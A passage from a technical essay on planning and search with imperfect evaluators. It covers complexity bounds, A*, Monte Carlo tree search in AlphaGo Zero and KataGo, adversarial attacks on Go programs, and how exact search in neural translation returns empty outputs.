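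Other results concern how many times a planner must call a simulator. *A Sparse Sampling Algorithm for Near-Optimal Planning in Large Markov Decision Processes* (Kearns, Mansour and Ng, 2002) gives a method for which this number does not depend on the number of states. From the current state, the method tries each of $k$ actions $C$ times in the simulator, does the same from every state it reaches, and continues for $H$ steps. It then works back from the last step, averaging over the samples of each action and taking the best action in each state. This small random sample of possible futures is enough to choose a nearly optimal action, but it requires on the order of $(kC)^H$ simulator calls. With 10 actions and 10 samples of each, looking 5 steps ahead takes about 10 billion calls, and looking 20 steps ahead takes about $10^{40}$.

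Kearns and colleagues also proved that a planner with only a simulator cannot avoid running time that grows exponentially with the planning depth $H$. Their example is a tree with two branches at each of $H$ steps and a reward at one randomly chosen tip. Nothing along the way indicates where the reward is, so the planner has to check a good share of the $2^H$ tips. For the same reason, the planner is protected from some of its evaluator's mistakes. If the evaluator overrates one tip and nothing elsewhere in the tree indicates which one, the planner will have as much trouble finding that tip as finding the reward.

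Search can also use early results to decide where to look next. The rule UCT, which Go programs adopted in the 2000s, runs many trials through the tree. At each branch it picks the option $i$ with the highest value of

$$X_i + \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln p}{n_i}},$$

where $X_i$ is the option's average reward so far, $n_i$ is how often the search has tried it, and $p$ is how often the search has reached the branch. The second term is a bonus for neglected options.

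Coquelin and Munos (2007), in *Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search*, designed a problem that misleads the UCT search rule. An agent makes up to 20 decisions, each time choosing to stop or go on. Stopping at once gives a reward of 0.95, each later stop gives 0.05 less than the one before, and going on to the end gives 1. Trials that go a little further and then stop get smaller rewards, which makes going on look worse, so UCT keeps returning to the early stops. As the chain of decisions gets longer, the number of trials UCT needs to find the reward of 1 grows like a tower of exponentials.

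Orseau and Munos (2024), in *Super-Exponential Regret for UCT, AlphaGo and Variants*, repaired an oversight in the proof and extended the analysis to the search rule in AlphaGo and its successors, assuming the program has learned no preference between the actions. For 20 decisions in this trap and a typical setting, their formula gives more than $10^{77}$ trials for the approximate search, whereas exhaustive search would take about a million. (They print an even larger number than $10^{77}$, which does not follow from the formula.) Coquelin and Munos's remedy also assumes that plans with the same first steps have similar values, so the search can discard whole branches early.

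Knowing which features determine an action's value does not always make planning tractable. *Exponential Lower Bounds for Planning in MDPs With Linearly-Realizable Optimal Action-Value Functions* (Weisz, Amortila and Szepesvári, 2020) studies a planner that is given $d$ features of every state and action and a guarantee that the true value of each action is a weighted sum of them. Only the $d$ weights are unknown. The paper proves that a reliable planner may still need a number of simulator calls exponential in $d$ or in the horizon, whichever is smaller. In its construction, each state has a huge number of actions, only one of which is best, and the only informative rewards come at the end, almost hidden by random noise.

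Small changes to the assumptions remove the difficulty. If nothing in the problem is random, an earlier method makes at most $d$ wrong choices. If the features describe the value of every policy, not just the best one, a polynomial number of calls is enough. An agent that already had the weights could pick the best action at once, so the theorem is about how hard it is to acquire a good evaluator, not to use one.

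Recent work has mostly mapped this border in more detail. *On the Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Transition Look-Ahead* (2025) shows that when agents can see random outcomes in advance, optimal planning takes polynomial time if they see one step ahead and is NP-hard if they see two or more. *Theoretical Foundations of max@k Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies problems in which an agent makes $k$ attempts and only the best one counts. It proves that exact planning for these problems is intractable, but that an agent can get within $\epsilon$ of the best value in time polynomial in $1/\epsilon$. For partially observed problems in which the observations reveal the hidden state, *Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs* (2026) reduces planning time to quasipolynomial, which grows faster than any polynomial but far more slowly than an exponential. *Frozen Policy Iteration*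 (2026) gives an efficient learning method for deterministic problems in which the features describe the value of every policy.

### How planners use structure

A worst-case theorem shows that every fast method fails on some problem. It does not show how often such problems come up, and the problems used in the proofs tend to be unusual. The look-ahead result, for example, relies on dense and irregular connections between states, and may not hold without them. Stacking blocks is a more ordinary task, and an agent can do it without searching by putting every block on the table and then building the stacks from the bottom up. This always works, though the plan may be longer than necessary.

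In one of Bylander's easy cases, operators have no preconditions, and finding a plan takes only polynomial time. This suggests that a planner can *relax* a hard problem by ignoring some of its constraints, solve the easier version, and use the answer as a guide, called a *heuristic*, to solving the original problem.

Route-finding shows how this works. Suppose a driver can leave home for one of three towns, and the search program A* (pronounced "A star") has to find the shortest way to a destination beyond them. The relaxed problem ignores the roads and lets the car drive straight across country. Its solution is the straight-line distance, which A* adds to the distance by road so far:

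| Town | Road from home (km) | Straight line to destination (km) | Total (km) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birch | 50 | 45 | 95 |
| Alder | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Cedar | 30 | 115 | 145 |

A* starts with Birch, which has the lowest total. The road onward turns out to be 55 km long, which makes the route 105 km. A route through Alder could still be shorter, so A* checks it and finds a winding road of 80 km, for a total of 120 km. Any route through Cedar must be at least 145 km long, so the 105 km route is the shortest, and A* can stop without examining any road beyond Cedar, even if there are thousands.

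That certainty depends on the estimates never being too high. Straight-line distances meet this condition because removing a constraint cannot make the best route longer. If the estimate for Birch were 75 km instead of 45, A* would check Alder first, find the 120 km route and stop.

The heuristic can also protect the driver from errors in the map. Suppose the map wrongly shows a 5 km road from Cedar to the destination. Exhaustive search would choose that route, which is apparently 35 km in total. A* never reaches that road because the straight-line distance has already ruled Cedar out. But if the same error were on the road from Alder, A* would send the driver that way. The heuristic protects against an error only if it steers the search away from that error. It can do so here because the straight-line distances come from a different source than the road lengths.

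Subgoals save even more work. If an agent with 10 actions and 20 steps knows a state that a good plan will pass through halfway, it can search for two plans of 10 steps each, which means $2 \times 10^{10}$ sequences instead of $10^{20}$. With three such states, evenly spaced, it needs only 400,000. However, the search will miss the best plan if that plan doesn't pass through the chosen states. *Abstraction* helps the agent choose them by leaving out detail at first. For example, a driver planning a long journey picks the motorways before the streets at either end.

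The alignment researcher John Wentworth argued in *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It* (2022) that capable search generally works in these ways. He wrote that many people picture search as "babble and prune", in which an agent generates whole candidate plans and throws out the bad ones, and conclude that training will not produce search because this is so inefficient. Wentworth agreed that babble and prune is inefficient but thought it was the wrong picture of search. Someone planning a trip to the grocery store notices that they have little free time but many shops to choose from, so they first look for a gap in their calendar and then pick a shop near wherever they will be, without comparing complete trips.

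Wentworth defined general-purpose search as any process that takes one of a wide range of goals and returns a plan that does well at it. He expected training to produce such search for two reasons. First, heuristics depend mostly on the environment, not the goal, so an agent that has learned to treat time as scarce can use that when planning either a meeting or a holiday. Second, every subgoal is itself a planning problem, so one search procedure that accepts any goal can replace many specialized ones. The second reason assumes that training favours compact solutions. One commenter doubted that assumption, but thought the existence of general methods for producing heuristics was a strong reason to expect search like A* to emerge. Wentworth's evidence comes from everyday planning and textbook algorithms, not from measurements of trained systems.

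Another commenter, Leon Lang, asked whether agents still have to list candidates at a lower level. Chess players seem to think of possible moves and evaluate them, and a computer that finds open shops has to go through a database. Wentworth replied that listing candidates is fine once the problem is small, but that most of the work is reducing a big problem to small ones, because listing becomes hopeless as the number of things to decide grows.

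An agent that compares only a few options at a time can select for its evaluator's errors as strongly as exhaustive search does, depending on where those errors lie. Suppose an agent makes 20 separate choices among 10 equally good options, scores each option with an independent, normally distributed error, and adds up the scores. If it takes the highest-scoring option each time, it overrates each choice by about 1.5 standard deviations of the error on average, and the whole plan by about 31. Exhaustive search over all $10^{20}$ combinations would select the same plan and overrate it by the same amount, although the agent has scored only 200 options. If the evaluator instead errs only about certain strange combinations of choices, an agent that builds its plan piece by piece never scores those combinations as a whole and has no tendency to seek them out.

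## Chess and Go programs, with and without search

Chess and Go suit these questions well because their exact rules let a program work out where any sequence of moves leads, and the final position settles who has won. Go has about $10^{172}$ possible positions, too many to search exhaustively, yet programs play both games better than any human. Researchers can switch off a program's search and measure how much strength it loses. They can also train an opponent to look for mistakes in the program's evaluator, then compare the damage this opponent does with the damage done by the program's own search.

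### How the search works

AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that DeepMind announced in 2017, chooses its moves by *Monte Carlo tree search*, and most of the other programs in this section use versions of it. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes the program's single neural network, which has two outputs. For any position, the policy output gives each move a probability, and the value output estimates the result on a scale from −1 (a certain loss) to +1 (a certain win). The policy output serves as the sceptic's generator, and the value output serves as the evaluator.

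The program builds a tree of positions that starts from the one on the board. For each move $a$ from a position $s$ in the tree, it stores the policy's probability $P(s,a)$, the number of times the search has tried the move, $N(s,a)$, and the average value of the positions it has reached that way, $Q(s,a)$. It then repeats three steps, which together make up one *simulation* or *visit*:

1. Starting from the position on the board, the program follows the move with the highest value of

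$$Q(s,a) + c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)},$$

where the sum runs over all moves from that position and $c$ sets how much the search explores. It does the same from each position it comes to, choosing on behalf of whichever player is to move, until it reaches a position that is not yet in the tree.

2. It adds that position to the tree and runs the network on it once.

3. It goes back along the path, includes the new value in the average of every move it followed, and raises each count by one.

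The second term of the formula is a bonus for moves the search has tried less often, as in the UCT rule. The bonus also depends on the policy, so a move with a low probability starts with a much smaller bonus. After the last simulation, the program plays the move it has tried most often.

Suppose a position has three possible moves, $c$ is 1, and the search has made 100 visits:

| Move | Probability $P$ | Visits $N$ | Average value $Q$ | Bonus | Total |
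|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 70 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.18 |
| B | 0.3 | 25 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.32 |
| C | 0.1 | 5 | −0.10 | 0.17 | 0.07 |

The next simulation follows B. If the averages don't change, the 99 after it also follow B, and B ends up with 125 of the 200 visits. The program then plays B, although the policy alone would have chosen A.

AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations per move in training, adding at most 1,600 positions to the search tree. On an empty board, there are about 130,000 ways to play the first two stones. The search can stay this small because the policy steers it away from most legal moves, and because the value output lets it evaluate a position without playing the game to its end. A trained policy can also get the search past the stop-or-go-on trap that Orseau and Munos analysed. If the policy strongly favours going on, the search reaches the reward in a few dozen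 simulations.

Averaging also limits the harm from a single evaluation error. Suppose the next position in branch B is really lost, but the network gives it a value of +1. B's average rises only from 0.20 to 0.23, because this is one of 26 evaluations. If the search used the branch's highest value instead, B would jump to 1. With averaging, the high value still draws more simulations to that position, and they evaluate the positions that follow it. If the network evaluates those correctly, the average falls and the search moves to other branches. More search doesn't help if the network makes the same mistake about every position the search can reach.

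### What search adds

Strength in chess and Go is usually measured on the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games. AlphaGo Zero was rated 5,185 with five seconds of search per move. When Silver and colleagues switched off the search and had the network play its most probable move, the rating was 3,055. By the Elo formula, the network alone would beat the full program about once in 200,000 games. But the network alone was nearly as strong as the first published version of AlphaGo, which was rated 3,144 and had used search to beat the European champion in 2015.

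Chess programs also lose strength without search. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues tested AlphaZero, a successor of AlphaGo Zero that also plays chess, and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on the same principles. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) reports on a newer program that runs on a home graphics card. The ratings below can be compared within a row but not between rows.

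| Program | Network alone | With search | Amount of search per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero (Go) | 3,055 | 5,185 | 5 seconds |
| AlphaZero (chess) | 1,777 | 2,470 | 400 simulations |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2,292 | 2,858 | 400 simulations |
| Program in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* | 1,658 | 3,251 | 100,000 simulations |

The first simulations add the most. In the newest program, going from 10,000 simulations to 100,000 adds only 137 of the 1,593 points. AlphaZero gains 215 points from looking just one move ahead, when it scores the position after each legal move and picks the best instead of playing the move its policy ranks first.

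These comparisons understate what search contributes, because the networks learned from it. In training, AlphaGo Zero played against itself and searched before every move. After the games, an optimizer adjusted the network to reduce

$$(z - v)^2 - \sum_a \pi_a \log p_a,$$

plus a small term that discourages large weights. Here $v$ is the network's value for a position and $z$ is the actual result, +1 or −1. The second part compares the policy's probabilities $p_a$ with the search probabilities $\pi_a$, which come from the visit counts. The network therefore learns to predict at a glance what the search would have chosen. The improved network makes the next search stronger, which gives the network something better to imitate. The version rated 5,185 went through this cycle for 40 days and 29 million games.

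*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) describes the same procedure for a Leela network in which earlier researchers had found signs of look-ahead. Switching off the search program therefore may not remove all planning.

The best-known searchless chess player also learned from a program that searches. Ruoss and colleagues took positions from 10 million human games and had Stockfish, the strongest chess engine at the time, examine every legal move for a twentieth of a second. This produced 15.3 billion scored moves and would have taken one processor 8,864 days. They then trained a network with 270 million parameters to predict the scores. During a game, the network scores each of the roughly 30 legal moves, and the program plays the one with the highest score. Each score has to account for everything that might follow the move.

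This program reached a blitz rating of 2,895 against human players on Lichess, which is grandmaster level. Against other programs its rating was only 2,299, while Stockfish, at the setting used to produce the training scores, was rated 2,713. Ruoss and colleagues offer possible explanations. People resign when they are losing badly and programs don't, programs may punish occasional tactical mistakes more severely, and ratings from the two groups of opponents may not be comparable.

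The program also had some help from search. In winning positions, many moves got nearly the maximum score, and the program sometimes switched between them without finishing the game. So when its top five moves all scored above 99% and Stockfish agreed, it played the one Stockfish preferred.

Searchless play has improved since then. The network in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024) was rated 2,347, compared with 2,299 for the earlier network on the same scale, and used a thirtieth of the computation per move. It learned from games that another, older network had played while searching 600 positions per move. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) describes a Leela network that plays at grandmaster level using only its policy. Other searchless networks are much weaker. The one in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality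 in Chess Transformers* (2025) had a Lichess blitz rating of 1,493, better than about half of the site's players.

The strongest chess programs still search. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) reports ratings of 3,652 for Stockfish and 3,444 for Leela on a standard list as of April 2026. Better networks have made these programs stronger without replacing the search. According to *Chessformer* (2026), Leela with a new 191-million-parameter network and its usual search has finished ahead of Stockfish in several elite tournaments. A program can play chess at grandmaster level without searching during the game, but so far not at the level of the best engines.

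More training can replace some search at a fairly steady rate. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained about 200 AlphaZero-style networks to play Hex, in which two players try to connect opposite sides of a board. Ten times as much computing in training made up for cutting search during play by a factor of about 15. At that rate, cutting a search from 512 positions to one takes about 200 times as much training. Jones had expected search to take much less computing than training, since search only has to deal with the current position, while training has to prepare the network for every position that might arise.

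The Hex experiments also bear on whether approximate search stays workable as problems grow. Each extra row and column multiplied the training needed for perfect play by about seven, which comes to a factor of roughly 120,000 between a 3×3 and a 9×9 board. Over the same range, the number of ways to arrange black stones, white stones and empty cells grows by about $10^{34}$ times. The training needed for a good approximation still rises exponentially with the width of the board, but far more slowly than the number of arrangements. This evidence comes from one simple game on small boards. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) notes that strength also grows predictably with training in Connect Four and Pentago.

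### The attacks on KataGo

KataGo is the strongest open-source Go program and learns in much the same way as AlphaGo Zero. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues estimate that its network plays like a weak professional without search, and that KataGo is superhuman with more than 128 search visits per move. They trained another program, the adversary, solely to beat KataGo.

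The adversary began with random weights and trained by playing against frozen copies of KataGo, which could not learn from their losses. It used the same kind of tree search as KataGo, except that it predicted KataGo's moves by running KataGo's own network. Wang and colleagues could therefore run the network on any position, but they did not use its weights. They started the adversary against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved it on to stronger ones as it improved. In the main attack, they then increased KataGo's search, up to 131,072 visits per move.

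Training the first adversary took only 0.13% as much computing as training KataGo, and it won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search. The adversary secured one corner and left scattered stones in the large area that KataGo controlled. KataGo's value output then put its chance of winning above 99.5%, and it passed. The adversary passed too, which ended the game, and it won because the rules in use gave KataGo no points for areas that still contained enemy stones. KataGo had trained under these rules at least as often as under any others. A little search, at 32 visits per move, was enough to stop KataGo from making this mistake.

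Wang and colleagues then barred KataGo from passing too early and repeated the attack. The new adversary, trained with 14% as much computing as KataGo, found a different weakness. In Go, a player captures a group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The adversary builds a small group, lets KataGo surround it with a ring of stones, and then surrounds the ring. KataGo could still save the ring at this stage, but its value output typically predicts a win with over 99% confidence, often until one move before the capture. By then KataGo can no longer save the ring, which is usually so large that losing it decides the game.

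| KataGo version | Visits per move | Games | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barred from passing early | No search | 1,048 | 100% |
| Barred from passing early | 4,096 | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| Original | 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| Original | 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| Original | 10 million | 50 | 72% |

Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware.

The adversary is otherwise a poor player. One of the paper's authors, a novice at Go, beat it, and after more than 2,300 games on a public server it had a beginner's rank. Its trick is simple enough that another author, an expert player, learned it from the adversary's games and won 14 out of 15 games against the top-ranked program on that server. He also won after giving the program nine free stones at the start, an advantage that would make a human professional almost certain to beat anyone. The trick works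 on other leading Go programs too.

More search makes KataGo harder to beat, but the adversary can adapt. Wang and colleagues took ten positions in which KataGo, with 1,600 visits, had missed its last chance to win. With 500,000 visits, it found a winning move in eight of them. Those positions came from an early adversary that had trained against KataGo with at most 256 visits. The final adversary set up its captures further in advance. In its wins against KataGo with 10 million visits, the capture came on average 8.4 moves after KataGo's last chance to win, compared with 6.4 in games where KataGo searched less. KataGo still chose a losing move with 1 billion visits in five positions from games it had lost with 1 million.

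Two more moves make a line much harder for the search to find. As a rough estimate, if each turn offers ten plausible moves, a particular six-move line is one of a million possibilities, and an eight-move line is one of 100 million. The search has little to guide it towards the right line while the network rates the ring as safe.

### Three defences

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, examined three defences and trained new adversaries against each.

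KataGo's developers introduced the first of these in December 2022. They started a small share of its self-play games, 0.08% at first, from positions in which the ring attack was already under way. The original adversary soon lost nearly all its games against the new networks. After Wang and colleagues trained it further, it won 47% of games against a May 2023 network using 4,096 visits per move. KataGo trained on such positions for another year. Tseng and colleagues then produced an adversary that lures KataGo into a larger, more elongated ring. It won 56% of games against the May 2024 network, even at 65,536 visits.

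They also found an attack that does not involve a ring. KataGo gives away two stones, apparently as if it could capture one back, but a rule against repeating earlier positions forbids the recapture. An adversary using this attack won 91% of games against a December 2023 network with 512 visits, but won less often against deeper search.

For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues alternated between training KataGo against the latest adversary and training the adversary against the improved KataGo. After nine rounds, KataGo reliably beat the adversaries it had trained against when it had at least 16 visits. The final round's adversary, trained with 26% as much compute as KataGo, still won 42% of games when KataGo had 65,536 visits. A separate adversary, not used in the earlier rounds, was trained with less than 5% as much compute as KataGo and won 81% of games at 512 visits. It won only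 4% at 4,096 visits, so the nine rounds had made KataGo harder to attack when it searched deeply.

The third defence used a different type of network. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which combines information from neighbouring points layer by layer. Its developer suspected that such a network learns a local rule for judging whether a group is safe, and that the rule fails on large rings. Tseng and colleagues instead trained a Go program with a transformer, which can relate any part of the board to any other. They estimate that with 32,768 visits the program plays at the level of the best humans. After further training against this program, an adversary won 78% of games when the program used 65,536 visits. The original adversary, which had not been trained against it, still won 2.5% when the program used 512 visits. They also mention another research group's hybrid of the two designs,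 which handled a set of ring positions better than a convolutional network but still had the weakness.

KataGo learned to beat each particular attack with fairly little computation, but failed against variations that humans find no harder to handle than the originals. Tseng and colleagues think that training on a large enough variety of attacks might work. The obstacle is the amount of computation needed to find them. In the nine rounds, training the adversaries took 18 times as much computation as training the defence.

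### Which errors self-play corrects

An outside opponent found all of these errors. KataGo's own search relies on the same flawed network for every move, yet KataGo plays at a superhuman level. Wang and colleagues estimate that it gains about 325 Elo points from 8 simulations per move and about 1,760 from 512. If search mainly led KataGo to positions that the network overrates, more search would make it weaker.

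Self-play is probably a large part of the reason. If the network overrates the positions that follow a certain attack, the search favors that attack, and the program plays it and loses. Training then lowers the value of those positions. Search tends to select overrated options, which harms an agent with a fixed evaluator, but in self-play it leads the program to the positions whose values most need correcting. Because the program plays both sides, it can also learn from any refutation that either side's search finds.

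This correction does not happen with the ring. One player has to attack the ring to expose the error, but in self-play both players use the same network, which rates the ring as safe, so neither is likely to attack it. The player with the ring then often wins, and training reinforces the high value. The network's estimate may even be accurate for the games that KataGo learns from. Tseng and colleagues also suspect that self-play is the cause, because a program that only plays opponents of equal strength may explore too little.

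Programs of this kind add some randomness to their moves in training, but that is unlikely to reveal a long attack. If an attack needed four particular moves, and a player made each one 1% of the time, the whole attack would come up once in 100 million games, even if every game offered an opportunity. KataGo had played about 57 million games when Wang and colleagues attacked it. Their adversary needed only about a million games, because each win over KataGo made it more likely to repeat the moves that led to that win.

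Errors like this sometimes affect ordinary games too. Monroe and Chalmers describe a game in which Leela was losing to Stockfish but built a fortress, a defensive position that the stronger side cannot break. Stockfish searched 11 billion positions and still rated its own position at +7, when +3 already means a better than 99% chance of winning. Its rating stayed above +3 for more than 100 moves, and the game ended in a draw. Monroe and Chalmers' network, without any search, rated a draw the most likely result. The search did not help Stockfish because its evaluator made the same mistake about every position the search reached. Stockfish missed a win because of this error, but it is still one of the two best chess programs in the world.

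KataGo's evaluator contains large errors, as the proponent in the forum dispute expected of a capable planner, but KataGo still plans well, as the sceptic expected an agent could. The adversary gave up ordinary good play, to the point of losing to beginners, to reach the few positions where KataGo's network is badly wrong. KataGo's own search instead looks for positions its network rates highly, and in most games these are good positions.

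However, board games are a favourable case for the sceptic. The rules define who has won, so the evaluator only has to predict a result that the game will eventually reveal. Go has no equivalent of the Liemonds, which the agent's evaluator would keep counting as diamonds however many the agent made. The program is also given the exact effect of each move. When a program has to learn those effects too, deeper search can hurt its performance, as it has in some Atari games.

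The evaluator in self-play also keeps changing in response to what the search finds. The adversary faced a frozen network, so it could keep exploiting any error it found. Any system that trains for a long time against a fixed evaluator could do the same.

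## Machine translation, where exact search did worse than approximate search

Exact search is infeasible in chess and Go, but researchers have run it in machine translation, using a neural network's scores. They compared the results with those of the approximate search that translation programs normally used. The translations found by exact search had higher scores but were much worse.

### How a program picks a translation

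A neural translation model writes from left to right. Given the source sentence and the words so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next word, and also to a marker that ends the translation. The score of a complete translation $y$ of a source sentence $x$ is the product of these probabilities:

$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{j=1}^{J} P(y_j \mid y_1, \dots, y_{j-1}, x),$$

where the last item, $y_J$, is the end marker. Each translation corresponds to a plan, and the model is the evaluator. With a vocabulary of 32,000 words there are about $10^{90}$ sequences of 20 words, so no program can score them all.

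The usual approximation is *beam search*. The program keeps a short list of partial translations, say 10. At each step it extends each one by every word in the vocabulary and keeps the 10 highest-scoring results. A finished translation stays on the list as long as its score is among the top 10, and the search stops when the top entry is finished. With a list of one, this is *greedy search*, which takes the most probable word each time.

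A poor translation can come from a *search error*, where the program misses the translation that the model scores highest, or from a *model error*, where the model gives a worse translation a higher score. Niehues, Cho and colleagues concluded in *Analyzing Neural MT Search and Model Performance* (2017) that search errors were rare, although the survey *Neural Machine Translation* (2019) remarks that they seem the likelier cause because beam search is so crude. They took lists of 50 translations from different systems and checked whether a model scored anything on another system's list higher than its own choice. In one test this happened for only 2.5% of sentences. But beam search had produced all the lists, so they probably all lacked the translations it tends to miss.

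### The empty translation

Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, replaced beam search with a method guaranteed to find the highest-scoring translation. The program first runs beam search and takes the score of the result as a lower bound. It then searches *depth first*, following one continuation as far as it will go before trying another. Each added word multiplies the score by a number below one, so a partial translation that falls below the bound can't recover, and the program abandons it. When the program finds a complete translation with a higher score, that score becomes the new bound.

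They tested the method by translating 2,169 English sentences into German. BLEU measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Search | Missed the highest score | Empty translations | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 73.6% | 0% | 29.3 |
| Beam of 10 | 57.7% | 0% | 30.3 |
| Exact | 0% | 51.8% | 2.1 |

For more than half the sentences, the model's highest-scoring translation contained no words, only the end marker. This was true of almost every sentence longer than 40 words or word fragments. A beam of 100 took ten times as long as a beam of 10 and still missed the highest-scoring translation for 53.6% of sentences. With a larger and better model, the empty translation scored highest for only 25.8% of sentences.

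Search errors had hidden the model's errors, so anyone who judged the model by its beam-search output would have thought it scored translations sensibly.

A model can be nearly always right and still assign its highest probability to an empty translation. Suppose every good translation of a sentence has 16 words, with two equally good choices for each word, which makes 65,536 good translations. The model divides 99.99% of the probability evenly among them and gives the remaining 0.01% to the empty translation. Each good translation has a probability of about 1 in 65,500, while the empty one has a probability of 1 in 10,000. Exact search therefore returns the empty translation, although random sampling from the model would produce it only about once in 10,000 draws. If the good translations had 13 words instead of 16, each would be more probable than the empty one.

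A beam of 10 avoids the mistake because, after four words, 16 partial translations each have a probability of about 6%, and they push the empty translation off the list. A beam of 10,000 would keep it. After 14 words, each partial translation has a probability of only about 1 in 16,400, so the empty one ranks first and the search stops.

In the forum dispute, the proponent argued that limited computing power makes an agent skip plans but doesn't selectively remove those that fool its evaluator. Beam search does remove them selectively, because at the first step the empty translation scores worse than partial translations, which have hardly lost any score yet. But this protection is accidental, and it weakens as the search gets wider. *If Beam Search is the Answer, What was the Question?* (Meister, Vieira and Cotterell, 2020) reports that BLEU on an English–French test fell from 36.4 with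 a beam of 5 to 14.7 with a beam of 500.

Exact search also took surprisingly little computation. In *Uncertainty Determines the Adequacy of the Mode and the Tractability of Decoding*, Stahlberg, Kulikov and Kumar (2022) found that it needed no more than 1,000 runs of the network for about half of their translation sentences, though some took 100,000 or more. The model's error probably helps, because an empty translation with a high score sets a high bound, which rules out nearly everything else early. When Stahlberg and Byrne required translations of a realistic length, the bounds were lower and the search was much slower, and they gave up on any sentence that took more than a day.

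### Why the top score goes to a bad translation

One explanation is a bias towards short outputs, since every extra word lowers the score. *Why Neural Machine Translation Prefers Empty Outputs* (Shi, Xiao and Knight, 2020) measured this effect in a German–English model. Each word of a correct translation had a log-probability of about −0.51, or a probability of 60%. A 20-word translation therefore scores about −10.2, lower than the empty translation's −9.41.

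The training data contained no empty translations, so Shi and colleagues asked why the model gave them even that much probability. They blamed two features of training. The first is *label smoothing*, which keeps the model from giving the right word too high a probability. Without it, the 20-word translation would score about −8.0 and beat the empty one at −8.94. But in a test with a very wide beam, removing label smoothing only reduced the share of empty outputs from 52.5% to 43%. The second is that all translations share one end marker. Because the marker is so common in training, the model gives it some probability even at the start of a translation. When Shi and colleagues used a different end marker for each length, the share of empty outputs dropped to 2.5%.

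Peters and Martins (2021), in *Smoothing and Shrinking the Sparse Seq2Seq Search Space*, changed the evaluator in another way. They used models that can give a word a probability of exactly zero, which standard models never do. Without label smoothing, standard models scored the empty translation above the beam-search result for 4% to 23% of sentences, depending on the languages, while the new models did so for less than 1%. With the usual amount of label smoothing, the problem came back in some languages.

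Length seems to account for most of exact search's disadvantage. When Stahlberg and Byrne made exact search return a translation of the same length as beam search's, both had a BLEU of 37.0 on the sentences where exact search finished. But correcting the length does not fix every problem with the model's top-ranked translations. In *Digging Errors in NMT* (2021), Yan, Meng and colleagues cut the share of empty top translations from 64.7% to 0.93% by adding machine-made translations to the training data. They also found that standard models ranked their ten or so highest-scoring translations by quality hardly better than chance, although the same models ranked random samples of their own output clearly better than chance. A model's score can therefore be informative about ordinary candidates but nearly useless for ranking the few that a thorough search would return.

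Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, blame the decision to search for the highest-scoring translation at all. The single most probable output, or *mode*, may be unrepresentative of a distribution that spreads over a vast number of sentences. They drew 1,000 random translations of each source sentence. For 47% of their English–German test sentences, all 1,000 were different. The empty translation appeared among the samples for between 3% and 33% of sentences, depending on the languages and the test, and usually only once. The random translations resembled human ones more closely in length and choice of words than beam search's translations did.

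They proposed choosing by agreement instead, using *minimum Bayes risk decoding*. The program draws a set of translations, 30 in their test, and picks the one most similar on average to the rest. An empty translation shares no words with the others, so it scores poorly. On test sentences from outside the training data, this method beat beam search when translating from English into Nepali and Sinhala, two languages with little training data. It did slightly worse than beam search when translating from those languages into English, and it also did worse in both directions between English and German.

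A mode can be very improbable and still be good, though. Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*, imagine a model of 100-word stories that misspells each word one time in ten. A random draw would be free of misspellings about once in 38,000 times (the paper prints a far smaller figure), yet any mode is spelled perfectly. They attribute bad modes to a small amount of noise with little variety. If a paper has $2^{100}$ possible good abstracts and the training data sometimes replace the abstract with one of ten bad texts, a perfectly trained model will rate a bad text highest unless this happens less than once in about $10^{29}$ cases. With only 20 good outputs, up to a third of the data could be bad before a bad text was rated highest. Noise cannot fully explain bad modes, because Shi and colleagues' models preferred empty translations even though their training data contained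 none.

Grammar correction provides good evidence for the role of variety, because a sentence usually has few acceptable corrections. Stahlberg, Kulikov and Kumar trained the same kind of network on this task. Beam search always found the highest-scoring output once the beam was wider than 10, and wider beams did not make the results worse.

Meister and colleagues asked why beam search does so well if it is a poor way of finding the highest score. They define the *surprisal* of a word, $u_t$, as minus the logarithm of its probability, and show that greedy search is an exact search for the highest value of

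$$\log P(y \mid x) - \lambda \sum_t \left(u_t - u_t^{\min}\right)^2$$

when $\lambda$ is very large. Here $u_t^{\min}$ is the surprisal of the most probable word at that point. A similar formula for sets of translations gives beam search. The penalty discourages any single very surprising step. In Shi and colleagues' example, the empty translation consists of one step with a surprisal of 9.41, whereas the words of the correct translation average 0.51. Meister and colleagues connect this with a hypothesis from cognitive science that speakers prefer to spread information evenly over a sentence.

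The proof is weak evidence for that hypothesis, since a large enough penalty for departing from a search's own choices would make almost any search "exact". The paper's experiments are stronger evidence, because penalties on high or uneven surprisal kept BLEU at about 36 even with a beam of 500. But dividing the log-probability by the sentence length kept it at 35, so most of the benefit may come from correcting the bias against long sentences.

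### Whether large language models do the same

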